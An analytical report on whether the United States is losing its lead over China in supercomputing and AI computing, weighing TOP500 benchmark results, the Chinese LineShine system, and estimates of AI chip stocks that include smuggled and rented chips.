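# The American lead in supercomputing and AI: whether it can be kept, and what losing it would mean for rivalry with China

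## Supercomputers, AI chips and how a national lead is measured

The United States has led the world in high-end computing for most of the computer age, and China is now its main rival. Both governments treat the field as a matter of national power. Scientists use the largest computers to simulate weather, new materials and nuclear weapons, and companies use a newer kind to train and run artificial intelligence. A country has a computing lead when it can use more or better computing power than its rivals. Whether the United States is losing its lead depends a good deal on which computers one counts. The TOP500 ranks supercomputers twice a year, and some people read it as a measure of a nation's technological prowess (Associated Press, 2026). LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026, but most of the largest known AI data centres are American.

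### Scientific machines and AI data centres

A supercomputer consists of thousands of processors, connected by a fast internal network, that work together on one calculation. A weather simulation, for example, divides the atmosphere into small boxes and assigns some to each processor. Each processor calculates how pressure, temperature and wind in its boxes will change over a short interval, exchanges values with the processors handling neighbouring boxes, and repeats this for the next interval, many thousands of times. Other simulations have a similar structure. The American government uses El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, to develop and maintain its nuclear weapons.

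An AI data centre also links thousands of chips, but uses them for different work. To train a model, engineers feed it enormous quantities of text or images and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time so that its predictions improve. When someone uses the finished model, the chips combine that person's input with the weights. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices.

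The commercial machines have also outgrown the scientific ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI systems. The largest in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, needed 300 megawatts of power and contained hardware worth about $7 billion. El Capitan and Frontier, the most expensive government machines, cost about $600 million each. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so these shares are approximate, but gaps in the data are unlikely to explain a doubling.

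### Why an exaflop is not always the same exaflop

Numerical precision is the number of binary digits, or bits, that a computer uses to store each number in a calculation. A 64-bit number carries about 16 decimal digits, a 32-bit number about seven, and a 16-bit number about three. The computer rounds the result of every operation to fit that length, and in a long simulation the rounding errors can build up until the answer is worthless. *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024) states that a numerical method run at 32 bits may deliver only three or four correct digits, which is why scientists treat 64 bits as their standard.

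AI needs less numerical precision. No single weight among billions matters much, so a small error in one rarely changes the output. As *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (2024) explains, models can stay accurate at 16 or even 8 bits, and the shorter numbers make computation faster and save energy.

The unit of speed obscures this difference. A flop is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and an exaflop is a billion billion of them per second. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, it would take about four years to match one second of work by an exaflop machine. A talk hosted by Argonne National Laboratory (2026) defines the flop for 64-bit numbers, as supercomputing specialists usually do. AI companies use the same word for 16-bit or 8-bit operations, which are far easier. An exaflop figure therefore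 means little unless the precision (the number of bits) is also given.

The size of a lead in computing power depends on the numerical precision at which it is measured. At 64 bits, Microsoft's Eagle runs at about 0.56 exaflops and Japan's Fugaku at about 0.44, a lead of about a quarter. At 8 bits, Pilz and colleagues put Eagle at 29 exaflops and Fugaku at 4.3, a lead of almost seven to one. The gap is wider at 8 bits because Fugaku has no chips designed for low-precision work.

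The two kinds of computing also increasingly need different chips. Chip makers now design mainly for AI customers, sometimes at the expense of scientists. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) note in *HPL-MxP Benchmark* that 64-bit performance fell when Nvidia, the dominant AI chip company, moved from its Hopper generation of chips to Blackwell. A country that buys the newest AI chips can therefore end up with a machine that is worse for scientific work, chip for chip.

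### Counting AI chips

An ordinary processor, or CPU, handles varied instructions quickly. An AI accelerator is a chip that does many low-precision calculations at once. The most common type is the graphics processor, or GPU, originally designed to draw images. To decide whether an unfamiliar chip counted as an AI accelerator, Pilz and colleagues looked for low-precision number formats, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, and very fast memory.

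The memory matters because a chip can calculate only as fast as its data arrives. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips beside the processor, joined to it by a very wide connection. It is fast but scarce and expensive, so designers often pair a little of it with a larger store of ordinary memory. LineShine's processor has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and up to 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*.

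Chips differ too much for a simple count to be useful, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. One method is to divide a system's 16-bit speed by that of a single H100. Summit, the leading American system of 2019, had about 28,000 older Nvidia chips, equal to roughly 3,500 H100-equivalents. Frontier's 38,000 chips equal about 14,600. Colossus had 200,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 14 times as many as Frontier.

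Pilz and colleagues warn that the unit is not standardised and gives only a general sense of scale. Elsewhere in the paper they use a different version, based on a system's best speed at 8, 16 or 32 bits. Both versions use theoretical peak speed, so when Chinese chips are compared with American ones, a chip with slow memory or poor software can count for as much as one that trains models well.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 was more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Dividing that total among countries is harder, because a chip may sit in one country, belong to a company from a second and serve customers in a third over the internet. Epoch AI estimates the computing that AI developers use separately from the computing they own, as its *AI Chip Users Documentation*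 explains. A national tally also has to choose between counting use and counting ownership.

### The TOP500's three tests

The TOP500 list of supercomputers began in 1993 as a one-off exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, Germany, and its organisers have published a new edition every June and November since. It ranks machines by one test, High Performance Linpack (HPL), and also includes results for two others.

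HPL measures how fast a machine solves a huge set of simultaneous equations at 64-bit precision. The task is to find x in Ax = b, where A is an n by n table of numbers. The program splits A into two triangular tables, then finds x by substitution. This takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and the score is that number divided by the time taken.

The HPL test suits machines with a lot of arithmetic power. Doubling the problem size, n, multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the memory traffic by only four, so on a large problem the processors rarely wait for data. Few real programs do so much arithmetic for each piece of data they move. Heroux and Dongarra warned that HPL had become increasingly unreliable as a guide for many important scientific applications. Their warning carried weight because Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, had introduced the Linpack benchmark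 and helped to found the TOP500.

A second test, High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), uses equations in which almost every entry of the table is zero, much as each box of air in a weather model affects only its neighbours. Memory traffic grows in step with the arithmetic, so the score depends largely on the speed of the memory and the network. On the largest machines, HPCG scores are around a hundredth of HPL scores. In HPCG Benchmark's *HPCG, HPL, STREAMS*, the test's developers treat HPL as an optimistic target and HPCG as a lower bound, with most scientific programs somewhere between.

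HPL-MxP, the third test, comes closest to AI work. The machine solves a set of equations as in HPL, but does the computation-heavy first stage at low precision, typically 16 bits, and then corrects the rough answer step by step until it meets HPL's standard of accuracy. The score is still calculated from the full (2/3)n³ operations, so a machine that finishes sooner scores higher. The results below are from the June 2026 list announced in TOP500 (2026), except Fugaku's HPL-MxP score, which dates from 2020.

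| Machine | HPL (exaflops) | HPCG (exaflops) | HPL-MxP (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (US) | 1.809 | 0.0174 | 16.7 |
| Frontier (US) | 1.353 | 0.0141 | 11.4 |
| Aurora (US) | 1.012 | 0.0056 | 11.6 |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 0.442 | 0.0160 | 2.0 |

Fugaku's HPL score is a quarter of El Capitan's, but its HPCG score is nearly as high. Aurora scores much higher than Fugaku on HPL and HPL-MxP, but only about a third as high on HPCG.

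HPL-MxP is still a poor proxy for training a model. Lockwood argues in *HPL MxP* that the low-precision stage takes nearly all the time on large problems, so the test mostly measures how fast a machine does low-precision arithmetic. Dropping from 16 bits to 8 would roughly double the score without changing the problem or the answer. Some operators began doing this around November 2025, and the rules now require at least 16 bits.

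### Machines that never enter

A larger weakness of all three tests is that owners decide whether to take part, and cloud companies mostly do not. Running Linpack ties up engineers and hardware that could be earning money, and publishing the result shows competitors what a company has. Eagle, an exception, ranked seventh in June 2026 with 14,400 H100 chips, but a 24,576-chip system that Meta disclosed in 2024 is not on the list. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer, but race not geared for* (2026) cites a finding by Pilz and colleagues that Colossus was probably already more powerful than El Capitan.

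Some owners keep their machines off the TOP500 for other reasons. The US National Security Agency stopped submitting its machines after 1998. The operators of Blue Waters, a large academic system in Illinois, declined to take part because they thought the ranking was a poor measure of useful work. The TOP500 is a good record of publicly declared scientific machines, but a weak basis for claims about a country's total computing power.

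### Who has led the TOP500

Only three countries have held first place. Of the 66 lists from June 1993 to November 2025, American machines led 38, Japanese 17 and Chinese 11.

The first TOP500 leader was the CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, at 59.7 gigaflops (billions of operations per second). The United States and Japan then traded the top position until 1997, when ASCI Red took the lead. Funded by the US Department of Energy's weapons programme, it was the first machine to pass a trillion operations per second. In June 2002 Japan's Earth Simulator took first place, and was nearly five times as fast as the American machine it displaced. In its history of the list, TOP500 calls that jump unparalleled. The Earth Simulator stayed first for five lists, until IBM's BlueGene/L overtook it in November 2004.

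China first took the lead in November 2010 with Tianhe-1A, a machine from its National University of Defense Technology that ran at 2.57 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop). Japan and then the United States soon overtook it. Tianhe-2, which used Intel processors, regained the lead for China in June 2013 and kept it for six lists. Sunway TaihuLight replaced it in June 2016, reaching 93 petaflops with Chinese processors, a year after Washington restricted chip sales to Chinese supercomputing centres. Together, the two machines led ten lists in a row.

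Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ended China's run at the top of the TOP500 list in June 2018 with 122.3 petaflops. Japan's Fugaku led from 2020 to 2022, when Frontier, also at Oak Ridge, became the first machine on the list to pass an exaflop. El Capitan, another American machine, took first place in November 2024. A year later American machines held the top three places, and TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) edition recorded JUPITER, in Germany, as the first exascale system outside the United States.

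That last entry accurately described the list but almost certainly not the world's supercomputers, because China had stopped submitting its largest machines. Tom's Hardware dates the change to about 2021, after American trade restrictions hit Chinese supercomputer builders, while Pilz and colleagues date it to 2022 and Reuters to 2023. There was probably no single date. China had 228 systems on the list in November 2019, 173 two years later and 40 by November 2025, as older machines dropped off and few new ones replaced them.

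Scientific papers by people who had used them revealed at least two Chinese supercomputers missing from the Top500 list, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3. Dongarra complained to Chik in a 2022 interview that their absence distorted the historical record (*No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*). A Chinese scientist blamed "trade frictions" with the United States, and Chinese researchers told Dongarra that they did not have permission to submit.

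Data Center Dynamics reported estimates of about 1.05 exaflops for OceanLight, which dates from 2021, and 1.3 for Tianhe-3. Fugaku, which led the official list in 2021, ran at 0.44, and Frontier joined the list a year later at about 1.1. If the estimates are right, China had the fastest scientific computer in the world in 2021 and may have kept that position until El Capitan arrived. No one has published a Linpack run that would confirm or refute the estimates.

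### Relative and absolute decline

A country's computing capacity can decline absolutely, or only relative to another country's, which can happen while both are growing. A country can lose first place in the supercomputer rankings without an absolute decline. When China's Tianhe-1A overtook the American machine Jaguar in 2010, Jaguar still ran at 1.76 petaflops. First place is a crude sign of either kind of decline because it compares only two machines. In June 2013, when China's Tianhe-2 took the top position, the United States had 252 of the 500 systems on the TOP500 list and China had 66.

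Even with perfect totals, a lead can grow by one fair measure and shrink by another. Suppose one country grows from 10 units of computing power to 20, while its rival grows from 2 to 10. The gap widens from 8 units to 10, but the leader has declined steeply in relative terms, from five times its rival's computing power to twice.

The ratio is a better guide to how long a rival needs to catch up. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled about every nine months. At that rate, the rival in the example would need about 21 months to reach the leader's present level if it started at a fifth of that level, and about nine months if it started at half.

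## The case that the United States is losing its lead

American worries about computing predate LineShine. In *The End of Military-Techno Pax Americana?*, Johnson (2019) expected competition in AI and related technologies, such as microchips, 5G networks and quantum computing, to narrow the technological gap between the great military powers, above all between the United States and China. Most of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both commercial and military uses. Johnson framed the rivalry in terms of polarity, or how power is distributed among states, and asked whether it would produce a world with two dominant powers or several.

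Johnson's forecast of a narrower gap is compatible with an American lead that lasts for decades. He also claimed that Washington saw Chinese work on AI as a threat to its first-mover advantage, the benefit of having developed the technology first, and would therefore tend to treat even small Chinese advances as a matter of national security. If he was right, alarm in Washington would grow whether or not the gap was closing quickly, so the alarm alone is weak evidence of decline.

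### What large American users thought in 2019

Neil Thompson, Chad Evans and Daniel Armbrust wrote *America's lead in advanced computing is almost gone* for Georgetown Public Policy Review after Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. They argued that American leadership was waning or already gone in nearly every major aspect of computing. In their view, an organisation with more computing power can develop products faster and more cheaply, and can attempt discoveries that its rivals cannot, so a country whose companies and laboratories fall behind in computing will fall behind in much else.

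The first evidence cited to show that China had caught up was the TOP500 list. About half of the listed machines were American until 2015, but China then overtook the United States by number of systems. China also moved ahead in total performance in 2016, though the United States later regained a slight lead. CDRinfo's figures for November 2019 fit this account. The United States had 118 systems, about half as many as China, but its machines were larger on average and supplied 37.8% of the list's combined performance, against China's 31.9%. "Near parity" was a fair description of the list at the time.

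Their case on algorithms is weaker. Americans had historically produced about two-thirds of the major improvements, but Thompson and his co-authors feared that this would not last because China was training more scientists and engineers. That is a reason to expect a decline later, but they give no count of recent Chinese improvements to show that one had begun. They also cite the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for outstanding scientific use of supercomputers, in which China had equalled or surpassed the United States over the previous five years. Five years of one prize is a small sample, but unlike the TOP500, the prize rewards what people accomplish with their machines.

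The most quoted part of the article is a survey that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Council on Competitiveness, an American business and university group, ran in November and December 2019. They sampled 120 organisations, including universities, national laboratories, federal agencies and companies, which by their estimate made up between a third and a half of the country's biggest computing users. Senior leaders at about 40 of them answered in detail. Of these, 42% believed Chinese competitors had outpaced their computing capabilities, and 79% believed those competitors were improving faster. In addition, 84% reported being short of computing power for important programs.

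With 40 answers, the 42% figure has a sampling error of about 15 percentage points in either direction, even if the 40 were a random draw. They probably were not, because two-thirds of the sample gave no detailed reply, and people who felt short of computing had more reason to give one. Many respondents also stood to gain from more government spending on supercomputers. Slightly more respondents, 44%, thought that Japanese competitors had outpaced them, which fits poorly with an account that singles out China.

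The three results also measure different things. A shortage of computing power is weak evidence of relative decline, since researchers everywhere can think of calculations too large for their machines. The 42% figure does concern relative position, but it means that most respondents did not think China had passed them. Only the 79% figure is lopsided enough to be meaningful in such a small sample, but it describes the direction of change, and a challenger that starts from behind can improve faster for years without catching up.

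The survey is decent evidence of what well-informed American users believed at the end of 2019. It cannot show how much computing power their Chinese competitors had, because respondents mostly could not inspect those competitors' machines. It also predates Frontier, El Capitan and nearly all of today's AI data centres.

### LineShine

LineShine's benchmark result supports the view that the United States is losing its lead. The Chinese supercomputer reached 2.198 exaflops on HPL, the 64-bit test that decides the TOP500 ranking, compared with 1.809 for the American machine El Capitan, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). LineShine was the first Chinese machine to lead the ranking since 2017, and it was still first in November 2026, when the top ten was unchanged (TOP500, 2026).

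Most of the fastest supercomputers pair ordinary processors with GPUs, which do the bulk of the arithmetic, but LineShine has no GPUs. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes a custom processor, the LX2, with 304 cores, each with its own circuits for multiplying matrices. The processor therefore does the work of an accelerator itself, and programs don't have to move data back and forth between two kinds of chip. The full machine has about 45,000 of these processors in some 90 cabinets, connected by a Chinese network called LingQi. Hardware development began in 2023, so the project took about three years.

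The table compares it with El Capitan, using figures from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

| | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| HPL result (exaflops) | 2.198 | 1.809 |
| Theoretical 64-bit peak (exaflops) | 2.736 | 2.821 |
| HPL result as a share of peak | 80% | 64% |
| Power (megawatts) | 42.2 | 29.7 |
| HPCG result (petaflops) | 22.00 | 17.41 |
| HPL-MxP result (exaflops) | 7.92 | 16.7 |

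El Capitan has the higher theoretical peak, but LineShine beat it on the test by reaching 80% of its own peak, compared with 64% for El Capitan. LineShine ran 22% faster but used 42% more power, so El Capitan is still more energy-efficient, even though it entered the list a year and a half earlier.

LineShine also leads on HPCG, which tests memory and network speed, so HPL's bias towards raw arithmetic does not explain its HPL lead. However, its lead over Japan's Fugaku is much narrower on HPCG. Fugaku has a fifth of LineShine's HPL speed but 73% of its HPCG score.

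LineShine came only fourth on HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision test, behind all three of the big American machines. Germany's JUPITER, which has less than half of LineShine's HPL speed, tied with it to three significant figures. LineShine did poorly because its LX2 processors do 16-bit arithmetic only four times as fast as 64-bit arithmetic, which limits the whole machine to a 16-bit peak of about 11 exaflops. Better tuning could raise its score, but under the test's present rules even a perfect run would leave it behind Frontier, which came third with 11.4 exaflops.

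The programs that already run on LineShine matter as much as its rank, because a machine can top a benchmark and still be hard to use. One program simulates the global atmosphere, oceans, land and ice on a one-kilometre grid, and covers about one simulated year per day. Another screened 10 trillion candidate drug compounds in 22.6 hours. The applications that Dongarra surveys achieved, on average, 84.4% of the ideal speed-up from spreading over more processors. This share, called scaling efficiency, tends to fall on very large machines because they spend more time exchanging data. Researchers used LineShine for 14 entries to the 2026 Gordon Bell competitions. Three became finalists for the main prize and three for the climate prize, so the pattern that Thompson, Evans and Armbrust saw in the prize has continued.

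### What nobody has said about the chip

LineShine's builders have not said exactly which processor model they used, who manufactured it or by what process. The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* mentions reports linking the chip to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company. Dongarra does not name the supplier of the high-bandwidth memory.

If a Chinese factory made all 45,000 of LineShine's processors with an advanced process and an acceptable share of working chips, China can probably build more such machines whenever it wants to pay for them. If the processors or the memory came from abroad, or from a stockpile, LineShine proves that Chinese engineers can design a first-rate supercomputer but is weak evidence of how many they could build. The machine's implications for American export controls depend on the same missing facts. The design is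 also not purely Chinese. The LX2 uses the Armv9 instruction set, the set of basic commands a processor can carry out, which the British company Arm licenses to chip designers.

China's decision to enter the ranking was unusual after its years of absence. According to The Next Web, Dongarra heard that LineShine's designers felt free to submit it because they had built it without government funding. Addison Snell of Intersect360 Research, a firm that studies the supercomputing market, was surprised that the machine's owners had submitted it, but not that it came first. Experts quoted in The Express Tribune (2026) thought the result might reflect Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency more than its position in AI.

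June 2026 is a poor date for an American loss of leadership, because China enters the TOP500 list only when it chooses to and will tend to appear when it expects to win. China probably had unlisted exascale machines well before LineShine, as insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted, so the change in 2026 was partly a change in what China disclosed.

### Patents and papers

The case for decline also rests on research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics on AI, puts China's share of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 at 74.2% and the American share at 12.1%, down from 42.8% in 2015. The decline is relative rather than absolute, since Americans received more than 15,000 AI patents in 2024, about four times as many as the whole world received in 2010.

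China also leads in academic papers, though by a smaller margin. It produced 17.8% of AI publications in 2024, and the United States produced 7.3%. Chinese papers received 20.6% of citations and American papers 12.6%, so the average American paper is still cited more often than the average Chinese one.

The United States still leads China in the most influential AI research, but the margin is shrinking. It contributed to 64 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 and 46 of those of 2024, while China's count rose from 33 to 41. (Papers with authors in both countries count for both.) These figures are better evidence that the United States is losing its lead than the patent total is, because a country cannot raise its count just by publishing more. The 2024 ranking may still change as citations accumulate.

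Patent counts require more caution because patent offices differ in what they will grant, and a patent may protect a trivial invention. Citations in later patents are a rough measure of a patent's value. American patents received 52% of all such citations between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents 30%. Part of that gap arises because the Chinese surge is recent and older patents have had more time to collect citations. But age does not explain the whole gap, since Stanford HAI estimates that 44% of Chinese AI patents remain uncited ten years after publication, compared with 19% of American ones.

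Inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country, which makes this test harder to interpret too. Still, American filings frequently cite Chinese patents, much more often than Chinese filings cite American ones. This could mean that American inventors find a lot of useful work in China. It could also reflect different citation habits, and the totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

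The paper counts cover only English-language publications, which probably understates China's output. The country is also unknown for 39% of the 2024 papers, but a very large share of those would have to be American to erase China's lead in volume.

Publication counts also leave out research that companies keep to themselves, which is a more serious omission. Industry produced more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, yet its contributions to the 100 most-cited papers fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024. Developers of several of the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose their training code or the size of their datasets. Much important American work is therefore not counted. Chinese companies also withhold research, but the United States produced 50 notable models in 2025 to China's 30, so the counts probably miss more American work than Chinese.

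Patent and paper counts are also only loosely connected to computing power, because a country can publish a great deal with modest machines. The counts support the claim that China now at least equals the United States in the volume of AI research, but they do not show which country can run the larger calculation.

### Bigger clusters and national fleets

The main reply to the LineShine result is that the largest American machines were never submitted for the ranking. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation told reporters that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the big cloud companies submitted their systems, The Next Web reports.

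A rough calculation suggests that Goodrich is right about at least some of them, even on the TOP500's 64-bit test. Microsoft's Eagle reached 0.561 exaflops with 14,400 Nvidia H100 chips. At the same speed per chip, about 56,000 H100s would match LineShine, and Colossus, with 200,000 chips, would reach nearly 8 exaflops. It would lose some speed to communication between chips, but it could lose two-thirds of its speed and still beat LineShine. Newer clusters are harder to judge, because Nvidia's more recent chips are weaker at 64-bit arithmetic.

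New hardware is also going mostly to machines of this kind. Only 27 systems on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest in the ranking's history. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes the drop to AI data centres, which take most of the new equipment and rarely appear in the ranking. The TOP500's organisers give a similar explanation in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) and cite an estimate that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

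The reply is a good answer to the claim that LineShine proves China has more computing power overall, but it is less relevant to American scientists. China has the fastest openly declared scientific machine, and company clusters are busy training models or serving customers. Those clusters do not speed up a climate simulation at a national laboratory unless the laboratory can get time on them.

A country's supercomputing capacity depends on more than its fastest machine, however. In November 2026 the United States had 163 systems on the TOP500 list and China had 18, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). China ranked seventh by number of systems. It had 30 in June, according to Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), so its total fell by 12 while LineShine held first place. The three largest American machines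 together reach 4.17 exaflops, nearly twice LineShine's speed.

The comparison of 163 with 18 has the same flaw as the one that worried Thompson, Evans and Armbrust, but in the other direction. It counts only machines submitted to the list, and The Next Platform (2025) names China's national laboratories among those that boycott it. A rough correction for the largest machines adds estimates for the unlisted OceanLight and Tianhe-3 to LineShine's result. This gives China's three largest known scientific machines a total of about 4.5 exaflops, slightly more than the three largest American ones. The two estimates are too uncertain for that difference to mean much, but they make it hard to argue that the United States still has a clear lead in the largest scientific supercomputers.

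## The case that the American lead in AI computing is growing

The American share of new AI computing power is rising. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes for itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, reports yearly figures from Epoch AI's chart that put the American share at 60–63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

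Epoch AI combines customs records with estimates of domestic chip production. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so most of them cross a border before use. Epoch AI then converts the number of chips into computing power. Banyan Hill reports that China received about 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average.

Customs records give only a rough measure of AI hardware imports. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) found that American imports under the customs code for GPUs are far smaller than expected from Nvidia's production, probably because many GPUs arrive inside graphics cards or servers, which have other codes. Including more codes risks counting ordinary laptops. Analysts must therefore estimate how much of each category is AI hardware, and they could easily be wrong by a few percentage points, but an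 error large enough to cancel a lead of seven to one is much less likely.

The yearly figures are shares of new supply, but supply is growing so fast that shares of the total stock soon become similar. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, roughly three-quarters of everything supplied between 2022 and mid-2026 arrived in the last 18 months, so the cumulative American share is close to the share for 2025. The cumulative share will keep rising as long as more than 72% of new computing power goes to the United States. China's share is falling even though its stock is growing.

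### Why estimates of China's share run from 5% to 15%

Other estimates of China's share fall on either side of 10%, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owns. Pilz and colleagues give 15%, with 75% for the United States.

| Estimate | China's share | What it counts | What it leaves out |
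|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by owner | Just over 5%, end of 2025 | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies bought | Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, other Chinese brands |
| Epoch AI, by location | About 10%, supplied since 2022 | Chips that ended up in China, including Chinese-made ones | Chips rented abroad |
| Pilz and colleagues, by cluster | 15%, spring 2025 | Known AI supercomputers | An estimated 80–90% of world capacity |

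The ownership figure is low partly because Huawei is the only Chinese chip designer it includes. Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI cards in China in 2025, about 812,000 of them from Huawei, according to IDC market research cited in SemiWiki's *Beijing pushes domestic chips over foreign tech to cut dependence*. The figure therefore omits about half of these cards, though not necessarily half of their computing power.

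The 15% figure comes from a list of individual machines. The list omits much of the world's capacity, so the figure depends on whether Chinese or American owners are more willing to disclose what they have, and it could be too high or too low. The list also predates most of the recent rise in the American share.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggled chips are the largest gap in the ownership figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total.

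Epoch AI estimated chip diversion from both ends. On the export side, indictments and news investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that were diverted or went missing. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of these. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, chips appear to be missing from the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But investigators surely miss a lot, so Epoch AI assumed that they detect between 10% and 80% of diversion, with a median of 25%, and scaled up its estimate accordingly.

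On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each one sells, which it assumed was usually between about 200 and 12,000 a year. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the export side. Both ranges are so wide that they were likely to overlap, so their agreement is weak evidence. Two earlier estimates, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk, also overlap with Epoch AI's. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for counting sellers, so these are not independent checks.

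Epoch AI's figures imply that smuggling raises China's share of the world's AI computing power from about 5.5% to 8.5% at the median estimate, with a range of 7% to 13%. The 300,000 H100-equivalents in known smuggling cases equal about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, so that legal total was about 1.2 million. The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3% of the world's stock, so the world's stock was around 22 million. That stock already includes the smuggled chips under other owners' names, so counting them as China's raises its total but not the world's.

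Trade statistics are separate evidence of the smuggling. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. China's customs records may include some smuggled hardware, which would help explain why China's share is higher when measured by location than by ownership.

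Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. An Nvidia chip can sit in Malaysia "while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", as the fund manager Stephen Wu puts it in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). Counting chips by owner or by location would leave that chip out of China's total. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* puts rented chips at two-fifths of China's AI computing power.

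ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count the chips China had obtained by every route, including rentals. A companion article estimated the total from the computing power that Chinese models need for training and everyday use. The two methods gave roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That would be 11–13% of a world stock of 22 million, although the counts may not refer to exactly the same date.

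These corrections can double China's share, but they leave it far behind. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Aqib Zakaria put the American stock at more than 30 million H100-equivalents as of October 2026. That is about ten times China's stock, even counting the chips China rents and smuggles.

### LineShine, Horinger and Colossus 2

Scientific supercomputers add little to these totals. LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the TOP500, is equal to roughly 11,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. It has 13,789,440 cores, or 45,360 chips with 304 cores each. Each chip can do 240 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with about 989 trillion for an H100, so together LineShine's chips reach about 10.9 exaflops. In 8-bit arithmetic, LineShine is equal to about 22,000 H100s, because its chips gain more speed than the H100 when they switch to shorter numbers.

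Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents measured at 8-bit speed, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is nearly four times LineShine's 22,000 on the same measure, but only about 7% of the size of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. This implies that Colossus 2 has more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents, some 50 times as many as LineShine, even though 8-bit speed is the more generous measure for LineShine.

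Huawei has not published Horinger's computing power, so Epoch AI estimated it from satellite images, as the Spanish technology site Xataka explains in *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The size and number of the cooling units indicate how much heat the buildings can shed, and therefore how much electricity the chips can use. Epoch AI checked this power estimate against the site's substation and backup generators. It then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate the mix of chips inside, arriving at about 105,000 of the Ascend 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B. The estimate of computing power could be off by a fair amount, but not by a factor of 14.

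Horinger grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about 104,000 by late December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. Xataka reports that Huawei's campus at Wuhu, in eastern China, may reach about 151,000 in December 2027. If both expansions finish on time, the two sites together will have about a quarter of the computing power that Colossus 2 has now.

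### Why Huawei cannot simply make more chips

Import figures would matter much less if China could build enough chips of its own. Epoch AI examined whether Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could catch up with Nvidia by 2030. It expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as powerful on paper, so Huawei's total computing power would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei.

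Broadcom is another large American supplier besides Nvidia. It works with Google on the AI chips Google designs, called TPUs, and shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than twice what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in the whole year.

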